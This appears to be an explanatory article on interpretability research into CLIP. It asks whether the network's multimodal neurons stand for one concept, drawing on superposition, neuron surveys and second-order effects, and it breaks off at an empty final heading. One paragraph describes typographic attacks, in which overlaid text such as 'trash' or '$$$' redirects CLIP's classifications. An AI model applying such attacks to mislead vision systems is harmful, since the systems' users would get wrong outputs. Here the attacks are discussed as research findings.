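# How monosemantic CLIP's multimodal neurons are

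## CLIP, its neurons, and what it means for a neuron to have one meaning

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. One side of the network processes images and the other processes text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes its design and training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image side's units individually. They found some that respond to the same subject as a photograph, as a drawing and as a written word, and called them multimodal neurons. The best known is a Spider-Man neuron.

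Such a unit seems to represent an idea rather than a shape or a texture. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of neural networks compute, disagree about whether it represents one idea or several. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about terminology, because they use "neuron" for three different things and have not quite settled what counts as a single meaning.

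### How CLIP is trained

Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images from the internet, each with accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, a list that started with common words from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A version that predicted the words without their order learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, three times as efficiently. CLIP drops word prediction and learns only to match each caption to its image, which gave a further fourfold gain in efficiency.

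An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. A final linear step brings both vectors to the same length, so that one can compare them. The measure is cosine similarity. For an image vector u and a text vector v,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

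Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, each image has one true caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log [ exp(k · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(k · s(i, j)) ]

The fraction is the true caption's share of the total score. Training also adjusts the scale factor k, up to a limit of 100. At that limit, a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies a caption's odds by about 22,000. The same formula, with images and captions swapped, scores each caption against all the images, and the full loss averages the two. Researchers call this kind of loss contrastive because it rewards a match only relative to the mismatches around it.

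CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes each category as a caption, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the caption most similar to the image. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

A photograph of a banana and a poster with the word "banana" on it are likely to attract similar captions, so CLIP's loss rewards an encoder for giving them similar vectors. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's abstract visual features are a natural result of aligning vision with text in this way. But the loss doesn't refer to individual neurons, so while it gives pictured and written bananas a reason to end up close together in the output, it gives no reason for one particular neuron to respond only to bananas.

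### Two vision encoders and three things called neurons

Radford and colleagues trained five CLIP models with a ResNet as the image encoder and three with a vision transformer, or ViT. The text encoder is a transformer in every case.

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones. RN50x4, the mid-sized ResNet that Goh and colleagues mainly studied, uses about four times as much computing power as the standard ResNet-50 and has 2,560 channels in its last convolutional layer. Each channel passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. An attention step then merges all the positions into a single vector. Researchers studying this encoder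 call each channel after the ReLU a neuron.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. ViT-B/32 divides a 224×224-pixel image into 49 squares and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, whose final state becomes the encoder's output. Twelve layers then update these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream.

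The MLP maps the vector to a wider hidden layer with one matrix, applies GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) to each hidden unit, and maps the result back to the original width with a second matrix. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) use "neuron" to mean one of these hidden units after the GELU.

The remaining, looser usage applies "neuron" to a residual-stream coordinate, one of the 768 entries in the vector that ViT-B/32 passes from layer to layer, or one of the 1,024 in the larger ViT-L/14. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, when they write that in the residual stream "no operation singles out the neuron axes". They are right about this, and it is the reason to distinguish the coordinate from the channel and the MLP unit.

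### Why a non-linearity gives an axis a claim to meaning

The activations of a layer form a vector, and one can describe a vector with any set of axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain when the original axes deserve special attention. If no non-linearity acts on the individual entries of the vector, as in the residual stream, one can multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix M and build the inverse of M into the weights that read from them. The network's outputs stay the same, but every coordinate now holds a different mixture of the original entries. Since both sets of coordinates give the same outputs, there is no reason to expect either set to line up with anything meaningful.

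A ReLU prevents this cancellation because it acts on each entry separately. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes on which the ReLU acts therefore have a role in the computation that arbitrary directions lack. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for them. By that usage, ResNet channels and MLP units are neurons but residual-stream coordinates are not, so finding several meanings in such a coordinate is poor evidence that neurons have several meanings.

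A privileged basis creates pressure for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. There is some evidence that the pressure has an effect. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that individual neurons predicted features of the text better than random linear combinations of neurons did. For CLIP, Goh and colleagues report that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, but they base this on qualitative experience rather than a measurement.

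### One concept, several facets, several concepts

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, such as bicycles. It is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, such as bicycles and wedding cakes.

A facet is one distinct kind of image that activates a neuron. Goh and colleagues give the example of a grocery-store detector that fires for both the outside and the inside of a shop, which look very different but are facets of a single concept. Every multimodal neuron has several facets by definition, since photographs, drawings and written words are different kinds of image. A neuron can therefore have one meaning even if the images that activate it look different.

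Real cases are harder to classify than bicycles and wedding cakes. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, even if people have no word for it. Their formal definition of a polysemantic neuron requires two "distinct" concepts, but their discussion refers to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective". The Spider-Man neuron, which also responds to spiders, fits the first wording better than the second, because a man in a costume and a spider are certainly distinct but hardly unrelated.

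The survey's definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation influence the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. This causal test is stricter than looking at what activates a neuron, which is how Goh and colleagues first examined CLIP's neurons.

Elhage and colleagues had a similar difficulty defining a "feature", their term for a property of the input that a network represents. Cat and car seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, and it is not easy to say why. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under this definition, if a larger network would give bicycles and wedding cakes a neuron each, then the neuron they share in the smaller network represents two features, however it came to do so.

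### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. RN50x4 has 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer, and its training data came from 500,000 search queries. Queries don't correspond one-to-one with concepts, and many of them overlap, but these figures suggest why the model might need to represent more features than the layer has neurons.

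The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Let the features be dogs, guitars and lighthouses. Draw a plane whose axes are the two neurons, and give each feature a direction in it, with 120 degrees between any two. If dogs lie at 45 degrees, guitars fall at 165 and lighthouses at 285. The neurons then take the following values, before any ReLU, when one feature is fully present:

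| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Guitar | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Lighthouse | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Neuron 1 is positive for dogs and for lighthouses, and neuron 2 is positive for dogs and for guitars, so both neurons are polysemantic. Cutting off the negative values with a ReLU would not change that. However, someone who looked only at the images with the highest values on neuron 1 would see only dogs.

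The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built can still recover the features. The small layer has no ReLU, and the next step takes the dot product of its values with each feature's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). For a picture of a dog, the dog direction gives 1, while the guitar and lighthouse directions each give −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A ReLU then sets the negative results to 0, leaving only the dog. If a dog and a guitar appear together, their directions partly cancel and each gives only 0.5. If all three features appear, their directions sum to zero, so every result is 0. This method works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and they seldom appear together.

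Elhage and colleagues saw this dependence on sparsity in such networks trained on synthetic data. In one experiment they gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have far more room. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

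Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove it. Their survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for every feature to have its own. Researchers who take the hypothesis seriously often look for features in directions in activation space instead of in neurons, using sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary.

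### The question and two answers

Dataset exemplars are the images in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly. A researcher finds them by running the dataset through the encoder and sorting the images by the unit's activation.

A multimodal neuron in CLIP is monosemantic if the images that activate it, whether strongly or weakly, all belong to a single concept. Goh and colleagues, who mainly studied the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, argue that most neurons there respond to many facets of one interpretable idea, and that a minority are polysemantic. They compare the typical neuron to a topic, which includes a subject and the things people associate with it. Gandelsman and colleagues, who studied MLP neurons in CLIP's vision transformers, argue that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones, and give the example of a neuron for ships and cars.

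## The case that most of these neurons stand for one idea

The main evidence for this view comes from Goh and colleagues, who examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and sorted neurons into families such as people, regions, emotions, holidays, brands and art styles. Whether such a neuron stands for one idea depends partly on how broad an idea can be, and that question arises even for their best-known neuron.

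### The Spider-Man neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron, unit 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, by looking at dataset exemplars. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, spider-themed icons, and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues also report that it responds to Peter Parker, the character's civilian identity, and to heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics.

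The word reaches the neuron as pixels, so a response to it means the image encoder has learned to read, at least to some extent. Goh and colleagues compare this with a person-detecting unit from Inception v1, an earlier image classifier. That unit responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

A photograph of a tarantula, a drawing of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" have hardly any shapes or colours in common, but they clearly share a subject. This is the main reason to think that a neuron responding to all three stands for one idea. If the neuron merely added up three separate detectors, it would be odd for all three to concern the same subject, and for the same coincidence to occur in many other neurons. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", and another responds to smiles and to the word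 "joy". Region neurons respond to a region's city names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and often to its position on an unlabelled world map.

Superposition doesn't readily explain these groupings. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, sharing neurons works best for features that seldom appear together. A thing and its written name probably appear together fairly often, on posters, packaging and book covers, so saving space would be a weak reason to combine them. It seems more likely that the encoder represents them as signs of the same thing, which the captions in its training data would encourage.

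### A sample of 50 neurons

The only direct count of how many neurons stand for one idea comes from a footnote in which Goh and colleagues report checking 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% (38 neurons) interpretable, 18% (9) polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6% (3) not yet interpretable. Because polysemantic neurons have their own group, "interpretable" here effectively means having one recognisable subject.

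Goh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. It matches the usual formula for a proportion p in a sample of n:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.76 and n = 50, the margin is 0.12. They give no interval for the polysemantic share, but the same formula yields 0.18 ± 0.11, or about 7% to 29%. That formula is crude for a count as small as nine. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 10% to 31%. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, that would mean roughly 250 to 800 polysemantic ones.

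If the three uninterpretable neurons all turned out to be polysemantic, the polysemantic share of the sample would rise to 24%. Most neurons would still have one subject unless at least 13 of the 38 interpretable neurons, about one in three, were also polysemantic.

Those intervals only account for chance in which neurons were sampled. They assume that the sample was random and every judgement was correct. The article doesn't explain how its authors chose the 50 neurons or how many came from each of the four models. They also judged the sample themselves and report no check by outside judges. That is a real weakness, since they had spent months finding meanings in these neurons and the boundary between a broad subject and two subjects is a matter of opinion.

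Goh and colleagues surveyed the layer using three kinds of evidence: dataset exemplars, feature visualizations (images synthesised by optimisation to activate a neuron strongly), and the English words that activated the neuron most when rendered as images. In photographs, feathers nearly always appear with beaks and sky, so exemplars alone may not show which of these activates the neuron, but a list of words has no background scenery. If all three kinds of evidence point to the same subject, a coincidence in the photographs is unlikely to be the explanation.

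However, all three methods search for what activates the neuron most. A neuron that responds most strongly to one subject and moderately to another could therefore pass as interpretable. Ordinary feature visualization can also miss some of a neuron's facets, so the same researchers developed a version that they can steer towards a chosen facet.

The word test also provides a count that covers a whole layer and requires less judgement. In RN50x4, 64 neurons (2.5%) had only geographic terms among their five most activating words, and the share in the other models was between 2% and 4%. Five words drawn at random from a dictionary would almost never all be geographic, so the words that activate these neurons clearly have a common theme, but not necessarily a single place. A neuron that responds to both Philadelphia and the Philippines, one of the "conjoined" cases that Goh and colleagues found,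 could also pass this test.

They estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional when less direct cases are included, such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". A looser definition raises the estimate to 8%. Deciding what a neuron is about evidently takes a good deal of judgment, even in a family as well defined as geography.

### What the neurons contribute to CLIP's answers

Goh and colleagues found single neurons easier to interpret than random directions, but that is a low standard. A random direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions gives each neuron a weight of roughly 0.02 (1/√2560), so it blends the responses of hundreds of neurons. Even a neuron that responds to two or three unrelated subjects would seem easier to interpret than such a blend.

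A better test is whether a few neurons are enough to recognise something. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier, which adds up weighted activations, to assign images to ImageNet's 1,000 classes using an average of only three neurons per class. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 56.4% of images. They acknowledge that this is poor by modern standards, but random guessing would achieve only 0.5%. The information that separates one class from another must be fairly concentrated in individual neurons.

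Those neurons could still have more than one meaning each. Suppose that one neuron responds to bicycles and wedding cakes, and another to bicycles and lighthouses. A classifier that adds the two will recognise bicycles quite well, because only a bicycle activates both. A second meaning may also do no harm if the test does not cover it. ImageNet has no class for people named Philip, so a classifier would lose no accuracy by using a neuron that responds to both that name and some object.

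The weights are more informative than the accuracy. One neuron provides evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses, jays and storks, another for guitars, violins, cellos and banjos, and a third for huskies, papillons and border collies. If a neuron combined two unrelated subjects that were both in ImageNet, we would expect its weights to favour two unrelated groups of classes, but these neurons show no sign of that. However, Goh and colleagues present them only as examples and do not say how many of the layer's neurons have such orderly weights.

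English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. They looked for the neurons that contribute most to matching an image with sentences such as "I feel bored", and found that a few neurons often suffice. Boredom is roughly the "relaxed" neuron plus the "grumpy" neuron, and jealousy is "success" plus "grumpy". To check these results, they fed the encoder a blank image, artificially raised the top neuron's activation, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word increased.

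This intervention partly meets the causal test in Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity, because it shows an effect for the expected concept but doesn't check whether unrelated concepts also change. Some of the sums are also less neat than the one for boredom. A neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed", and the researchers manually removed neurons that respond to letter pairs before presenting the results.

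Further evidence comes from typographic attacks, in which someone writes misleading text on an object or image. OpenAI's announcement of the findings describes a finance neuron, unit 1330, that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues found several attacks by looking for neurons that respond to text in this way. They overlaid the text on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Dollar signs changed CLIP's answer to "piggy bank" in 36.4% of cases, and the word "trash" changed it to "waste container" in 95.4%.

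CLIP evidently uses the written word as evidence for the object, as we would expect if the two were facets of one concept. But the neuron that suggested the "trash" attack also responds to necklaces, so a neuron's text response can lead to a correct prediction about CLIP even if the neuron also responds to something apparently unrelated.

### Topics rather than grandmothers

Most of the neurons that Goh and colleagues describe also respond, more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. The researchers treat these associations as part of one subject rather than as second meanings. They compare the neurons to topic features in word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words so that related words lie close together. A topic feature for mornings would be high for "sunrise"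 and somewhat lower for "breakfast" or "alarm clock". On this reading, the Spider-Man neuron represents the whole subject of Spider-Man, including spiders.

Goh and colleagues contrast this with the "grandmother neuron" of neuroscience, a hypothetical cell that responds very specifically to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. They think the associations set CLIP's neurons apart from what many neuroscientists mean by the term. They are also wary of the milder term "concept neuron", because it might encourage people to read too much into these neurons. They therefore make a weaker claim than a casual reader might assume, that a typical neuron responds to one central idea and to things related to it.

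OpenAI likens the Spider-Man neuron to a human neuron that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) says they appear to represent the meaning of a stimulus regardless of how the observer experiences it.

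Yet *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) points out that the famous "Jennifer Aniston" cell later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a television series. The paper leaves open whether such a cell codes for only one concept. Similarly, Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they did find one for the series *Friends* that fires for her.

Reading each neuron as standing for a topic makes the case for one idea more plausible, because it explains the weaker responses instead of dismissing them as noise. It also makes the case easier to satisfy, because a broad enough topic could cover almost any combination of responses. For example, a Hitler neuron responds to German food, which could count as an association with Germany or as a separate subject.

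This flexibility has limits, however. If a neuron represents a topic, its response should weaken as the association with that topic becomes looser, and the Trump neuron's responses to different politicians roughly follow this pattern. Goh and colleagues also did not use the idea of a topic to excuse every mix of responses, since they classified nine of their 50 neurons as polysemantic.

Even if a neuron has only one subject, some subjects have no neuron of their own. According to Goh and colleagues, CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many neurons, or in some more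 complicated structure. If so, neurons with other apparent subjects must carry a little information about San Francisco. This is a problem for the strict view that each neuron stands for only one idea, but less of a problem for the claim that one idea mainly activates each neuron.

### Later attempts to check the claim

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 50-neuron survey using independent judges on the same layer. Several later studies are similar, but each measures something slightly different.

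Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the same kind of neuron in RN50x16, a larger ResNet. Several attention heads read each neuron, and each head can send its signal to CLIP's output in a different direction. When Bu and Gandelsman allowed each neuron only one direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron, it recovered to 70.0%.

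A single direction captures most, but not all, of what these neurons contribute to classification. The remainder may reflect related meanings. For example, unit 624 contributes most on images of butterflies, while its path through one head contributes most on images of butterfly clothing. Here the extra direction corresponds to a narrower version of the same idea, which is consistent with the topic reading.

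But Bu and Gandelsman also report that these neuron-head pairs, including the butterfly one, are still polysemantic. A pair can only contribute if its neuron is active, so any mixture of meanings in the pair must also be in the neuron. A single direction also doesn't guarantee a single meaning. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction approximates each neuron's effect well in CLIP's vision transformers, but they still regard those neurons as polysemantic.

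*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) comes even closer to the original layer. It generated descriptions for 512 of the 2,048 last-layer neurons in CLIP's ResNet-50, and often identified the particular word or subject that activates a neuron. This is consistent with neurons having recognisable subjects. However, the method aims to describe any neuron, so we can't infer from the number of descriptions how many neurons have only one subject.

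Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a much larger experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose 84 units at random from each of nine vision models, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP vision transformer. For each unit, thirty crowd workers saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then judged which of two new images activates it more.

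With natural images, the workers answered correctly about 80% of the time in the easiest version of the task. Guessing alone would give 50%, so this figure isn't comparable to Goh and colleagues' 76%. If workers either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60% of trials. Performance also fell sharply when the new images were slightly less extreme. The task doesn't require a unit to have one meaning, either. If the nine strong images show both bicycles and wedding cakes, a worker can still easily match a new bicycle to them.

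The experiment supports Goh and colleagues' choice of layer, because units in later layers of both CLIP models were much easier to interpret than those in earlier ones. But averaged over the layers tested, people found neither CLIP model's units easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, also called Inception v1, the network Goh and colleagues used as a contrast. CLIP's units may still respond to more abstract subjects than those of older networks.

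Some similar examples exist in vision transformers. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites Ghiasi and colleagues, who found CLIP features for death and for music, each of which responds to images that do not look alike. The closest thing to a recount is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which examined MLP neurons in several sizes of OpenCLIP, an openly available family of CLIP models. It distinguished "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in an independently trained model, from the rest.

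GPT-5.4, a model that can interpret images, judged the neurons in place of humans. For each neuron, it was given the 20 most activating images, along with maps of where in each image the neuron was active, and judged whether a single visual feature explained them all. At each model size, it judged five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons. In larger models, the share it classified as monosemantic was higher among Rosetta neurons and lower among the rest.

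The judgements seem to have some validity. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 used the top images to predict which of ten further images would activate a neuron, and was right 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. But GPT-5.4's instructions allowed any shared texture, shape or colour to count as one feature, so a neuron for stripes would qualify without representing an idea. The images also came from an image generator given ImageNet class labels. They probably contained few written names or comic-book heroes, so they would have revealed little about the other facets of a neuron like the Spider-Man one. Dravid and colleagues recommend treating the results as relative trends. They add that a neuron for cats and dogs could count as monosemantic if the relevant concept is mammals, and as polysemantic if it is species.

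The two groups also grow at different rates. The number of Rosetta neurons in vision models rises roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. If that pattern holds for CLIP generally, larger CLIP models have more neurons with a clear single subject, but these are a smaller share of the network.

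## The case that the neurons mix unrelated concepts

Goh and colleagues classified 18% of the neurons they sampled as polysemantic, and they describe several such neurons individually. Gandelsman and colleagues studied a different type of CLIP encoder with a different method, and concluded that each of its neurons corresponds to several concepts.

### Neurons whose concepts share a spelling

Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors, and another to Christmas and the word "ass". No ordinary topic covers both actors and dinosaurs, so it doesn't help to think of these neurons as topics. The concepts do share part of their spelling. Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip all begin with "Phil", while "actor" and "velociraptor" both end in "tor".

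A neuron that responded only to the letters "Phil" would have one meaning, and the layer does contain neurons like this, such as a detector for "-ing". But Goh and colleagues say that the concepts in the Philadelphia neuron and others like it overlap superficially in one facet and then spread out in different directions. They call such concepts "conjoined". An angel neuron, which they mention only briefly, seems to combine concepts in the same way, because it responds to both the words "Los Angeles" and California on a map.

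When a neuron seems to respond to two subjects, it may be detecting a simple feature that both contain. Researchers concluded that one unit in Inception v1 detects cats and cars independently, rather than a shape shared by cats' eyes and headlights. Feature visualization of the unit produced a whole cat's head, whiskers included, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. A conjoined neuron also seems to detect its subjects independently in most facets, but in one facet they share a simple feature, such as a run of letters.

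Goh and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for conjoined neurons. Such a neuron might be a remnant from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the two words apart. The words might still be hard to tell apart in some circumstances, for example in very large type. Or sharing a neuron might let the layer pack its concepts more efficiently, as in the superposition hypothesis. Comparing copies of the network saved during training could show whether these neurons begin as spelling detectors, but the researchers report no such comparison.

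Another of their results is some evidence that similar spellings still confuse the encoder. They turned words into images, recorded the layer's activations for each one, and subtracted the average over many words. The words with activations most similar to those for "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". For "xbox", they include "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". The layer as a whole evidently mixes similarity of spelling with similarity of meaning, so at least one neuron probably does too.

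Superposition alone is a less satisfying explanation. It favours mixing concepts that rarely appear together, but most pairs of concepts rarely do, so it doesn't explain why neurons would mix those with similar spellings in particular.

Goh and colleagues also warn that the links may be coincidences. Concepts have names, colours, shapes and settings, so people who look for a resemblance between two of them will often find one. One could check this by asking people to look for links between concepts taken from different neurons. If they found as many as between concepts from the same neuron, conjoined neurons would need no special explanation. The neurons would still be polysemantic, because the caveat only concerns why particular concepts share a neuron.

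### From one neuron to CLIP's output

Gandelsman and colleagues examined MLP neurons in CLIP's vision transformers, mainly ViT-B/32, which has 3,072 per layer. They wanted to know what each neuron contributes to the encoder's output, because they could compare that contribution with CLIP's text vectors.

When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. The same researchers had found earlier that the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP layers to the output are almost constant across images. The simplest approach, following the addition straight to the output and ignoring the layers in between, therefore can't show what a neuron distinguishes.

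Another common approach is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average and measures how the output changes. This includes the neuron's effect along every route to the output. However, many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept, and later layers can compensate for an ablated neuron, so the output may hardly change even if the neuron normally contributes a lot.

Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured the second-order effect, which travels from the neuron through the attention heads of later layers and from there directly to the output. For an image I, it is

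φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I) · (P W w)

The sum runs over every attention head in the later layers and every position i in the image. Here pᵢ(I) is the neuron's activation at position i, and aᵢ(I) is the weight the head gives that position when it updates the class token. The other terms don't depend on the image. The vector w is what the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, the matrix W transforms what the head reads, and the matrix P is the encoder's final linear step.

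For each head, then, P W w is a fixed vector, and the image determines only how much of it the neuron contributes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch and 0 elsewhere, and a head gives this patch a weight of 0.3. Through that head, the neuron adds 0.6 times the fixed vector to the output. The neuron's second-order effect is the sum of its contributions through all the later heads.

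To compare this with ablation, they applied both methods to all the neurons in layer 9. Replacing the activations with averages left CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet at 52.3%, while replacing only the second-order effects with averages reduced it to 29.6%. Removing this one route by which the neurons affect the output does more damage than removing every route because the second-order calculation leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so later layers cannot compensate.

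Second-order effects are therefore useful for seeing what a neuron normally contributes, but they don't measure how much CLIP depends on it. They also leave out how a neuron can change other neurons' activations and which positions the later heads attend to. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed neither of these.

### One direction and 128 texts

"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" finds that each neuron's second-order effect, meaning its effect on the output through later attention heads, is significant for less than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with its average hardly changed accuracy when this was done on all the images where the effect was small. Doing the same on just the 100 images where it was largest reduced accuracy significantly.

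This makes the neurons quite selective but leaves room for several concepts. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images for each of its 1,000 classes, so 2% of the images could include every picture from 20 classes.

A neuron's effect could point in a different direction for each image, because the heads have different fixed vectors and their weights vary. Gandelsman and colleagues took the images on which a neuron had its largest effects and calculated the first principal component of those effects, the direction along which they vary most. In layer 9, this direction explained 48.2% of the variance, while the first principal component of the effects that ablation measures explained 11.0%. Accuracy barely fell when they approximated the effect of every neuron in a layer using only that neuron's first principal component.

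More than half of the variance therefore lies outside the direction they described. That variance seems to matter little for classifying ImageNet photographs, but it might matter more for the people, places and written words that interested Goh and colleagues, few of which have an ImageNet class.

A neuron with one output direction can still have two meanings. Suppose the text vectors for "yacht" and "limousine" are at right angles, and a neuron's direction lies halfway between them. Whenever the neuron is active, it pushes the output towards each word with 0.71 of its strength (the cosine of 45 degrees). If both yachts and limousines activate it, a picture of a yacht will also raise the score for "limousine", unless other neurons offset the increase.

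To find out what a direction represents, Gandelsman and colleagues expressed it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Here r is the neuron's direction, each t is the vector for a text, and each γ is a weight, which may be negative. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit selects the texts. It first picks the text that best matches r, then repeatedly picks the text that best matches the part of r still unexplained, readjusting all the weights at each step. It chose from either a list of 10,000 or 30,000 common English words or a set of about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's classes.

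The experiments used between 4 and 128 texts per neuron. With 128, CLIP came close to its original accuracy. A typical neuron may have fewer than 128 meanings, though, because several texts may describe the same thing, and a text with a negative weight may only be there to cancel an unwanted part of another.

A long enough list of texts can also reproduce a direction that has no clear meaning. The output space of ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions. If text vectors were spread evenly through it, 128 texts chosen at random would capture about a quarter of the squared length of any direction. An algorithm that can choose from tens of thousands of texts will capture much more. The recovered accuracy shows that the texts preserve the direction, but it doesn't show that each text names something the neuron detects.

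### Yachts, limousines and a bullmastiff

The first few texts are the most informative. These are the first four common words for each of the neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues use as their main examples:

| Neuron in layer 9 | First four words |
|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 391 | woodworking, swelling (negative weight), cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
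| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

They highlight neuron 2914 because it pushes the output towards both boats and cars, and they report large effects on pictures of both. When the algorithm chose from image descriptions instead of words, the first four it chose for this neuron mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand, and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

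A broad theme of wealth might still cover the yachts, limousines and cabriolets, as luxury transport, along with the pinstriped suits and celebrities, but the motorhome and the bullmastiff are harder to fit into it. It wouldn't matter much if we had no everyday word for this theme, since Barez and colleagues point out that a concept need not have a natural human description.

The other three neurons look even more like topics. Neuron 4 seems to be about winter, if "closings" refers to schools shut by snow. Neuron 2137 could be about sweets and cocktails, and neuron 391 is mostly about wood, although one of its image descriptions mentions beach accessories. Someone who accepted the comparison with topics could reasonably say that each has a single subject.

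However, four texts may give too simple an impression, since Gandelsman and colleagues note that further concepts start to appear among each neuron's top 50 images. But they publish descriptions of only eight neurons, don't explain how they chose them, and don't count how many neurons in a layer are polysemantic. Their examples make it plausible that mixing is common in these encoders, but don't establish that every neuron mixes concepts.

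### What a neuron detects and what it adds

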